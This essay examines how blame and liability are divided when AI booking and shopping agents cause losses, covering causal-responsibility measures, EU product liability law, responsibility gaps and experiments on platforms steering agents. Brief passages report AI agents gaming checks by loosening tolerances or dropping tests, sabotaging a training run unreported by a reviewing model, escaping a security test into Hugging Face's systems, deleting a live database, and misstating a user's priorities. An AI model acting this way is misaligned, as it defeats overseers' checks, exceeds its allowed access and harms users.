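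Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer another way to handle such cases, which is to change other facts until the cause in question becomes decisive. If k is the smallest number of changes needed, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Anything that cannot become decisive this way is not a cause and scores 0. Their main example is an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote changes the result, but if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. Five changes are needed, so each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In an election that actually ends 6–5, each of the six voters for the winner has a degree of 1.

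In the breakfast example with two errors, each has a degree of 1/2, because it becomes decisive once someone corrects the other. For the $60 overcharge, the missing fee and the missing check are already decisive, so both have a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a bill. In the 11–0 election, they add up to 11/6. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The degrees also depend on how one describes the outcome. If the question is why the user lost any money at all, all three faults in the original booking drop to 1/2, because correcting one of them still leaves some loss.

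Critical causes can also differ in size. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses under 1,000 pounds of garbage. One person left 900 pounds and another left 100. The basic measure treats both people alike, although many would blame the first more. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the causes, but someone then has to choose the weights.

### Blame when decisions follow one another

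An agent and a platform may interact many times, and each may adapt to the other. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study groups of agents that cooperate over many steps. They define the total blame as the gap between the best result the group could have achieved and its actual result, and they ask how to divide that gap fairly.

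They prove that no method can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The shares should add up to the whole gap. Agents that contribute equally should receive equal blame, and agents that contribute nothing should receive none. An agent that improves its performance while the others stay the same should never receive more blame as a result. The Shapley value meets the first three conditions but not the last. The but-for method meets the last, but the blame it assigns can add up to more than the loss, as it did for the hotel booking.

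An agent's Shapley value can rise when the agent performs better. Suppose a booking agent learns to work around a platform's missing fees. Repairing the platform's data then becomes less valuable, so the data fault appears less serious and some of the blame can move to the agent. In a simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues let one agent override another's moves. The Shapley value did not give the overriding agent the least blame when that agent had an accurate model of its partner and responded as well as it could. A liability rule that copied the formula could therefore discourage some improvements.

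The researchers propose a compromise that never assigns more than the total loss and satisfies a weaker version of the condition on improvement, but it can leave part of the loss unassigned. They found a similar trade-off when the investigator has to estimate how the agents behave. Using the best estimate typically put too much blame on an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A cautious method never assigned any agent too much blame, but it assigned less in total. In a booking dispute, an unassigned loss would presumably stay with the user.

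How responsibility is divided also depends on the definition of a cause. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison only because the antidote is there. A standard definition counts the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, since the poison would have killed him without it. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. To avoid such results, the researchers propose a definition that takes account of what each party knew when it acted. When they compared the definitions on a card game, correcting for these problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change between 50% and 112%, depending on the method for assigning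 responsibility.

A platform's error usually harms a user through what the agent does next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) offers a way to separate such indirect effects by splitting the effect of one action into the part that passes through other agents' later actions and the part that passes through the environment. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems with several language-model agents, this line of theory has informed newer methods for finding the causes of those systems' failures, though that does not show how well the methods work on real records.

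### What each component should have done

All these calculations compare the actual booking with one in which every component did its job, so someone has to decide what those jobs were. If the platform's only duty was to show the full price before payment, it met that duty at checkout, and the company behind the agent is responsible for the whole $90. If instead an agent may rely on a listed price, the missing check is no longer a fault, and the platform is responsible for $60. The platform's share can be $0, $30 or $60 depending on how those jobs are defined, although everyone agrees on what happened.

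Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives an example from fraud detection. A model assigns a transaction a risk score of 0.72. The system sends transactions to a reviewer only at 0.75 or above, so this one goes through, and it turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it too low, or the threshold may have been too high for that type of transaction. A reviewer can't tell which from the numbers alone, and different teams or companies may be in charge of the model and the threshold.

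Sharma's simulation also needs a standard. It measures an agent's own contribution to a loss against the best available program without inside information. If someone wrote a better program, some losses that now count as unavoidable would become the agent's fault. Standards can also come from ordinary expectations. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the definition of a cause to allow for what is normal or typical, because people's causal judgments depend on it. Agents that buy things are so new that there is little agreement on what normal care requires of them.

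Each company's share also depends on how many components are counted. Suppose the payment company could also have compared the charge with the user's limit, and an investigator counts its failure to do so as a fourth fault. The overcharge now requires three faults, each with a Shapley value of $20, so the platform's share falls from $30 to $20 even though its conduct has not changed. Companies would have good reason to argue about how many parts a system has.

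Even an agreed causal share is not the same as fault. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that person could have expected before acting, given what they knew or should have known. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows who it is. The one who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

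This would make a large difference to the platform. If it reasonably believed that 95% of agents check the total before paying, it would expect its data error to cause an overcharge only with the other 5%, so its degree of blame would be 0.05. If it should have known that half of all agents skip the check, its degree of blame would be 0.5. The missing fee has the same causal effect on this guest's booking in both cases.

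A component also cannot pay its own share. One participant in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* assigned 10% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Someone else has to cover the AI system's 15%, which would raise the deployer's share to 55% if it fell to the deployer, or reduce the compensation if it fell to the victim. It is equally unclear who should pay when a causal analysis assigns $30 to "the model", because the model's developer and its deployer could each have added a check.

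These difficulties matter less if the user can be compensated before responsibility is divided. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from either one. If that rule covered the overcharge, the guest could demand $60 from either the platform or the agent's deployer and leave the two companies to divide it. This is close to holding the deployer responsible first and letting it recover the money later, except that the guest could also claim from the platform.

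### The EU's new product liability rules

EU law will soon make it easier to sue the suppliers of software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and does not require proof of negligence. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date by a day, so the directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

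The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats an AI system's developer as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. The directive also treats a manufacturer as remaining in control of a product for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

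Liability extends to components, including some digital services. The directive's example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Such a service counts as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it, for instance by authorizing another company to supply it. A platform's price feed might qualify if the agent's developer had formally integrated it, but not if the developer had only made the connection technically possible. The platform could object that a wrong price is information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

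Injured people often cannot see why software failed, so the directive helps them with evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. According to EUbusiness, a claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving the case may only have to show that a defect was likely or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

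These rules do not cover the loss in the hotel dispute, though they would otherwise help a great deal. The directive compensates people for death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data. Under it, "pure economic loss" does not by itself trigger liability. The user overpaid by $60 and bought a $30 breakfast, so the whole $90 loss is purely economic and falls outside the directive. According to the European Parliament's summary, online platforms can be liable for defective products sold through them, but a hotel stay is a service, so this provision does not help the user either.

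If an agent deleted a family's photos and no other copies existed, the family could have a claim, at least for the cost of recovering them. If the family could restore the photos from a backup free of charge, there might be no material loss to compensate. PocketOS, the company whose live database a coding agent deleted, could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim and data used for professional purposes does not qualify.

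The directive leaves other claims intact, so a European guest could still sue under a contract or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made some negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. The proposal might also have covered financial losses in countries whose law covers them, because it was not limited to physical damage. But a booking agent would hardly have counted as high-risk, and for other systems the presumption would have applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, and the guest's chances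 under negligence law still depend on the country.

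## The case that blame falls on no one or on the wrong person

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that a person or firm failed to take reasonable care. If an agent misreads a request in a way nobody expected, everyone involved may have acted reasonably, in which case the claim would fail. One worry about AI agents is that such cases will become common and no one will answer for the harm. Another is that people will find someone to blame anyway, usually whoever was closest to the accident.

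### When nobody could foresee or control the error

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who is in control. It describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. For example, people who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, which no buyer expects, the manufacturer is responsible.

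Machines that learn do not fit this pattern. In one of Matthias's examples, an office elevator adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted this. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", in which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the machine did.

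The argument only partly fits booking agents. Most of them run on language models that do not keep learning between updates, although their developers still cannot predict every output. Matthias also requires more foresight than statistics can provide, because knowing that 97% of elevators run almost perfectly does not rule out an error by any one of them. But a travel company that knows its agent misreads one request in a hundred can set money aside for refunds, add an approval step or delay the launch, even though it can't tell which request will go wrong. Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote, writing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly disclosing their dangers.

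In the hotel example, the $440 charge leaves no gap in responsibility. Anyone building a booking agent can foresee that it might exceed a spending limit, and one rule would prevent it. The misread breakfast request comes closer to such a gap, since no simple rule catches every misunderstanding.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

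Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the automation handed control to the pilots without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and sounded again whenever a pilot started to correct the mistake. French investigators described problems with system feedback and training as well as the crew's errors, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

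US aviation regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Elish adds that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot has officially failed.

She sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognize the woman as a pedestrian, and that the car's own emergency braking was off in autonomous mode. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

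Elish studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and a few well-chosen accidents can't show how common the pattern is. The pilots and the safety driver also made real mistakes. Elish herself gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Its operators had almost no way to notice the error, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after highly publicized accidents.

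Even in a $90 hotel dispute, an approval button could have a similar effect to the pilot-in-command rule. If the user confirms a booking summary that does not mention breakfast, the agent's provider can say that the user approved the booking. Whether that is fair depends partly on how often people notice such omissions.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems. The first is the culpability gap that Matthias described, in which a harm occurs but nobody deserves blame for it. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to others because they relied on a system they don't understand, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from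 a government agency, for example because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design, manage or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the training or motivation to do it.

These gaps can all arise without machine learning. Large bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before AI, because many people each contributed a little to a bad result. AI makes the chain of contributions longer and parts of it harder to understand.

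Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the travel company refunds the full $90, the guest loses nothing. But the company's staff may still be unable to explain why the agent treated breakfast as optional, and the platform's engineers may still think checking fees is someone else's job.

### An agent has nothing to lose

A human travel agent who ignores a client's budget may lose the client or the job, and that risk can influence the agent before the booking is made. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that software lacks this restraint. Its operators can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but it has no career or reputation to protect. The software chooses the action, while the consequences fall on the people and organizations around it, a mismatch he calls "accountability asymmetry".

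DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The quickest solution may be to loosen a numerical tolerance or drop a diagnostic test, so that the run finishes but hides a real problem. A scientist who did this on purpose would know that someone might find out. An agent may also be able to predict that the change will hide the problem, but that doesn't mean it will have to bear the consequences.

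One objection is that society already handles this with other machines, such as autopilots, by holding their makers and users accountable instead of the machine. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but points out that liability usually takes effect after the damage. To prevent the damage, the liable organization has to set up controls that operate before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions, a separate approval step and a way to undo changes. His central rule is that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it. A second AI model is not necessarily an independent check. In one simulated test by Anthropic, an agent sabotaged a training run, and the AI model reviewing its record did not report it.

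Developers could instead try to build agents that care about their own future. DeBardeleben thinks this could backfire, because an agent that wants to keep operating has a reason to resist shutdown or hide its mistakes.

His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how much the fear of consequences improves human decisions. He admits that this pressure is often weak. Penalties during training can also make an agent less likely to overspend, even if it has no stake in the outcome. Still, the practical advice doesn't depend on a precise comparison, because a spending limit built into the payment system works whether or not the agent has anything to lose.

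### Blame for deployment, payment without blame, and talk of autonomy

A company that puts an unpredictable agent on the market has made a choice, even if it could not foresee a particular mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for that decision if the weapon kills civilians. They say the same of a car company manager who approves a vehicle knowing that no one can sufficiently predict its behavior. This answers much of Matthias's argument, but only for people who knew about the risk and could have stopped the deployment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find it harder to apply to developers, who have less say in such decisions. It is harder still to apply to a consumer who trusted an assistant's advertising.

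Some harms may remain for which no one deserves blame, and that may be acceptable. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that society can accept this if the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the difficult part is deciding what counts as reasonable for AI, and they do not want engineers alone to decide it.

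Strict liability makes a party pay without proof of fault, which avoids the question of blame. For a $90 loss, this would give the guest most of what matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that it is not enough in general, because a rich company may accept the payments as a cost and because risky conduct goes unpunished until someone can prove harm.

Many supposed responsibility gaps may also disappear once investigators look at what people decided beforehand. In July 2026, an agent escaped from an internal OpenAI security test through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person had directed each step, but DeBardeleben notes that OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and relied on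 containment that failed. He objects to saying the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it.

*The Accountability Vacuum*, an AIhub essay from the same month, argues more broadly that describing a system's ability to work independently as moral agency lets people deflect responsibility. Both companies and users can do this. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) warns that people may excuse a harmful result by saying "the system decided", or follow a system's advice without examining it.

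### Whom people blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested how people assign blame when AI systems cause harm. The results describe opinions and cannot settle who ought to be blamed, but they matter in practice because jurors and customers act on such opinions.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with people in the UK and the US. In the first, 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decided by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of each on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78.4 and the user 45. The effect size (*d*<sub>z</sub>), which is the average difference between each participant's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences, was 0.66.

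About 160 other people then read one of three versions of the story.

| Who made the decisions | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Effect size (*d*<sub>z</sub>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and told the AI to hack accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose to hack accounts | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

Who chose the harmful method mattered most. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference. The hotel booking resembles the middle version, since the user set the goal and the agent chose the room. But bank hacking is a crime with millions of dollars in losses, and people may judge an overpriced room differently.

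In a later study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants then blamed the user less, but their blame of the AI hardly changed, so the absence of a company from the original story does not fully explain why they blamed the AI. In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants assigned the user an average blame of 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the AI was described as a single system. The two groups came from separate studies, so the comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that a company could shift blame toward or away from users by changing how it describes its system.

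In the three experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), by contrast, participants never blamed property that can act by itself more than they blamed its owner. The difference may be partly because Henry Brown, the user in Carro and Lagnado's story, did not own the AI and only had an ordinary account. Research on driving is also mixed. A 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated car less than its human driver when both made mistakes, as Elish's argument would predict, but other researchers have found more blame for automated drivers.

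A direct test of Elish's idea would keep a person's formal role the same and change only how much control they really have. Liu and Li (2026) came close to this with 300 adults in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, but their three scenarios changed the AI's function, the human's authority and the opportunities to intervene all at once, so the design cannot isolate the effect of control.

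*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* examines how people reassign an AI system's share of the blame when the law does not allow the AI to be at fault. In this 2026 experiment, 199 mock jurors in the US each judged two of four cases. In one of the four, an AI system deleted business files from a shared server. Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the deployer.

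When the AI was removed, some of its share of the blame went to the user, the victim or both, rather than all to the deployer, in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed it (73%). Part of this is expected, because scaling up the remaining shares in proportion raises each of them. After the researchers allowed for that, the user or the victim still received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the deployer's fell to 30%.

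The 27% figure is better evidence of misplaced blame than the 73% figure, which depends on the assumption that the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share. But participants may have had good reasons for some of those 26 changes. In the deleted-files case, for example, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

The researchers propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect from the deployer even if jurors put most of the blame on a user who cannot pay. This rule would not help in the 23 judgments where only the victim's share of the blame grew, because victims generally lose compensation in proportion to their own fault. In the hotel booking, the guest is both the user and the victim, so any blame shifted to the guest would reduce what they could recover.

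## Whether biased data, model limits and misread intent can be told apart

The mock jurors who divided fault among victims, users and deployers had only a written story as evidence. Researchers who build their own online shops have better evidence because they can repeat the same purchase many times and change one thing between runs. If the agent then buys the wrong product more often, the change is a cause of the extra errors.

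Three comparisons of this kind would help explain the hotel booking error. An experimenter could add the missing $30 fee to the platform's data, keep the agent and the request the same, and count how many $440 charges disappear. Giving the incomplete data to a more capable agent would test for a model limit. To test for misread intent, the experimenter could reword the request without changing its meaning and see whether the agent still treated breakfast as optional. An agent's choices vary between runs even with the same data and request, so each comparison needs many runs.

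### The same shop with and without steering

A platform can steer an agent without telling it anything false, by presenting the same options in a way that favors those the platform prefers, for example by listing them first. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, measured the effect of steering in nine simulated marketplaces for short-term lodging, groceries, freelance services and other purchases. Each marketplace was modeled on a real platform, with search, filters, product pages and a checkout.

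Each request contains firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and preferences, such as the lowest price. The researchers build the catalog so that exactly one product both meets every requirement and is the best on every preference. A program can then check from the order whether the agent bought that product, and nobody has to judge how the user would weigh one preference against another.

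The agent attempts each task in two versions of the shop. One version, the matched control, has no steering. The other uses eight kinds of steering toward products that the researchers pick at random from those that are not the best. Both versions have the same request, products, prices and stock, and in both the agent can find every relevant fact before it pays. The loss from steering is R₀ − R₁, where R₀ is the share of control runs that end with the best product and R₁ is the same share for runs with steering.

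Across 52 tasks and five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of steered runs. The most resistant model, GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Most of the wrong purchases benefited the platform. Agents bought one of the six promoted products in 1.3% of control runs and 62.8% of steered runs. These products were usually poor substitutes. Failed runs in the steered shops averaged about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the purchase served the user's preferences.

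The control runs also reveal errors unrelated to steering, since agents missed the best product in 21.4% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, hardly ever bought a good product and had an average score of 0.011, so its low rate of buying promoted products on the general retail site (13.3% of steered runs) doesn't show that it resisted steering. To this extent, the method separates a model's general weakness from its response to the platform.

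### What each kind of steering does alone

Li and colleagues also tested one kind of steering at a time on the 20 general retail tasks. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol 60 times under each condition, again at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons before acting. Without steering, it bought the best product every time.

| Steering | What the platform does | Best purchases | Loss (points) |
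|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored placement | Puts promoted products in labeled slots near the top | 63.3% | 36.7 |
| Preferential ranking | Lists favored products first | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| Drip pricing | Reveals part of the price late | 83.3% | 16.7 |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects extras or upgrades | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| Promotional framing | Highlights discounts and reference prices | 93.3% | 6.7 |
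| Friction | Adds steps to reach other products or undo a default | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Trust signals | Gives badges and prominent reviews to favored products | 96.7% | 3.3 |
| Scarcity and popularity | Displays low stock or high demand | 98.3% | 1.7 |
| All eight | | 51.7% | 48.3 |

The losses from the eight techniques taken separately add up to 105 points, more than twice the loss from all eight together. Many of these techniques seem to exploit the same weakness, so an agent misled by a sponsored slot might have failed anyway because of the ranking. Removing sponsored placement from a shop that also uses the other seven would therefore probably recover much less than 36.7 points. The loss attributable to one technique depends on which others are present.

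In a further test to isolate the effect of prominence, the researchers moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. The agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 afterward. Purchases rose from 0 to 48. Better visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent had usually seen the product before the move and never bought it.

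Drip pricing is the closest match to the missing hotel fee. In *CAVEAT*, the search results list the price of a product's basic version, and the price of the version the user needs appears only on the product page. With this technique alone, the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra made 35 wrong purchases in 60 runs, and every one was of the product priced this way. The result is also relevant to accidental gaps in data, because the agent would see much the same thing.

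Sometimes the agent found the right product and then rejected it. Li and colleagues identified 23 runs in which the agent had misread, forgotten or misjudged a decisive fact, most often by confusing the list price with the final price. The errors occurred in 19 combinations of model, task and shop version, and in 13 of those combinations another run handled the same fact correctly and succeeded. The information was available and the model could use it, so these look like model errors, though a clearer price display might have prevented some.

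### Priorities the user never stated

Misread intent is harder to isolate, because an agent that understands a request can still search badly. Li and colleagues therefore changed the request and kept the shop the same. Users asked for two things without ranking them, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop, and the researchers reversed their order in the request. GPT-5.6 Sol, now at high reasoning effort, shopped from catalogs of 2,112 products.

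In 45 of 50 runs, the agent bought the product that was best on the first-mentioned preference, out of those it had inspected. When the researchers reversed the order of the preferences, it bought the best product on the new first preference in 41 of 50 runs, so word order very likely affected its choices. In its explanations, the agent sometimes claimed that the user wanted to prioritize the first-mentioned preference, though the user had not said so in the request.

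The platform did not cause the difference between the two sets of runs, because the products and their attributes were the same. But each catalog contained one product that was best on both preferences, and an agent that found it would have had no tradeoff to make. In all 100 runs, the agent stopped within the first three of 88 result pages and never reached that product. Although the test was designed to isolate misread intent, the wrong purchase also depended on how the model searched and how the platform ordered its results.

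An agent's searches may not reveal how it understood the user. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) compares reports by an Anthropic agent and an OpenAI agent for users with different priorities. Runs of the Anthropic agent shared an average of 41% of their search words when the priority was the same and 33% when it differed. The OpenAI agent's search wording did not differ detectably between priorities, and neither did the sources that either agent cited. Yet all of the OpenAI agent's reports for users who prioritized resilience compared exposure to economic and advertising cycles, while only one of its other reports did. An investigator who looked only at that agent's searches could wrongly conclude that it ignored the user's priority.

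### One loss that two parties could have prevented

In the steered retail shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. The shop, products and requests were the same at both levels.

This makes it difficult to say who caused the original loss. Turning off the steering recovers all 48.3 points that the low-effort agent lost, while leaving it on and raising the reasoning effort recovers 38.3. The deployer can correctly argue that the loss would not have happened without the platform's steering, and the platform can correctly reply that higher reasoning effort would have prevented most of the errors. Adding the two amounts gives 86.6 points, which counts part of the loss twice, as the but-for test did with the hotel overcharge.

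If the high-effort agent would have made no mistakes in the control, the Shapley value assigns about 29 points to the steering and 19 to the low-effort setting. The experiment shows that the loss comes from the combination of this agent and this shop. But as with the missing hotel fee, these shares depend on what each party should have done, which the experiment cannot determine. If low effort is good enough for ordinary shopping, for example, the platform is responsible for all 48.3 points.

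The deployer can also improve an agent's choices without changing the model. Li and colleagues gave agents a structured procedure. The agent first lists the user's requirements, preferences and any stated priorities, and the list stays fixed during the search. Before buying, the agent can use a tool that checks whether it has searched enough and whether any missing or conflicting fact could change the choice. In the steered retail shop, the procedure raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.7% to 66.7%. Written advice to do the same things raised it only to 30.0%, although the agent took nearly as many extra steps as it did with the procedure.

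The contrast was larger in the big catalogs. Even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in none of 50 steered runs, compared with 90.0% of control runs. It did so in 80.0% of runs with the structured procedure, 66.7% with the checking tool alone and 6.7% with the written list alone, so incomplete searching was a much bigger problem here than a distorted record of the request.

The procedure took 2.6 times as long as ordinary browsing on the retail tasks, and deployers that used it would have to pay for the extra computing. It also needs a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached 4.2% with the procedure and 22.9% after the researchers trained it to follow the steps. A deployer that chose the small model might have the right procedure in place and still buy the wrong product most of the time.

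*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tests how planted promotional text affects agents, including text in an agent's search results. For most models and product types, higher reasoning effort had little or no effect on whether the planted search text worked. A deployer that pays for more reasoning may therefore protect users from a biased ranking but not from a seller's planted text.

Causes of error can also make each other worse. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error how to profit from a shopping agent's biases. The platform controls the ranking, and the sellers control their product descriptions. Affonso measured the outcome as the quality of the purchase minus its price, averaged over many rounds.

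Consumers did 27.0% worse than in a fair market when only the platform learned, and 9.6% better when only the sellers learned, partly because the sellers with the best products could afford the most persuasive descriptions. If the two effects added up, consumers would lose 17.4% when both learned. They lost 37.1%, so more than half of the harm arose only because both parties were exploiting the agent at once. With an agent that responded to the sellers' descriptions but not to position, badges or decoys, consumers gained 10.3%. The shopping agent in this model is a formula that Affonso calibrated to earlier studies, so these percentages illustrate how the causes can interact but do not estimate losses in real markets.

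### How the order of options affects different models

Earlier experiments also found that an agent's choices depend on how a shop arranges its products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built ACES, a mock online shop that randomizes product positions, labels, prices, ratings and review counts. On a real site, the products at the top may also be the best ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from that of quality.

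They analyze the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product j a score U(j) by adding up the effects of its position, labels, price, ratings and reviews. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

exp(U(j)) / [the sum of exp(U(k)) over all products k].

In the 2025 experiments, the platform's "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to a product's score with Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being bought would rise to 24.3%, or to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would reduce that 10% chance slightly, to between 7.9% and 8.9% depending on the model.

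Product position may explain the apparent conflict between the last result and *CAVEAT*, where sponsored placement did the most damage. ACES measures the effect of the label on a product that stays where it is, whereas a sponsored slot in *CAVEAT* also moves the product near the top. Agents may discount the label and still buy the product because of its position.

The value of a product's position differed between models. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could have more than doubled the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move was worth a price increase of only 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. It weakened the top-row advantage for Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not eliminate it. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of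 a web page.

A model update could reverse the effect of a product's position. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly less likely to choose a product in the top row. After Google replaced it with the final version, a place in the top row raised the odds of a purchase by about 80%. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper also changed, although the products stayed the same. The model's provider caused this shift, and a platform or seller might not know about it.

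Besbes and colleagues have since used ACES to test newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. Position effects still vary from model to model, and the agents are still less likely to choose products labeled as sponsored and more likely to choose the platform's own picks. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that controlled changes to shop pages shift agents' choices predictably and substantially.

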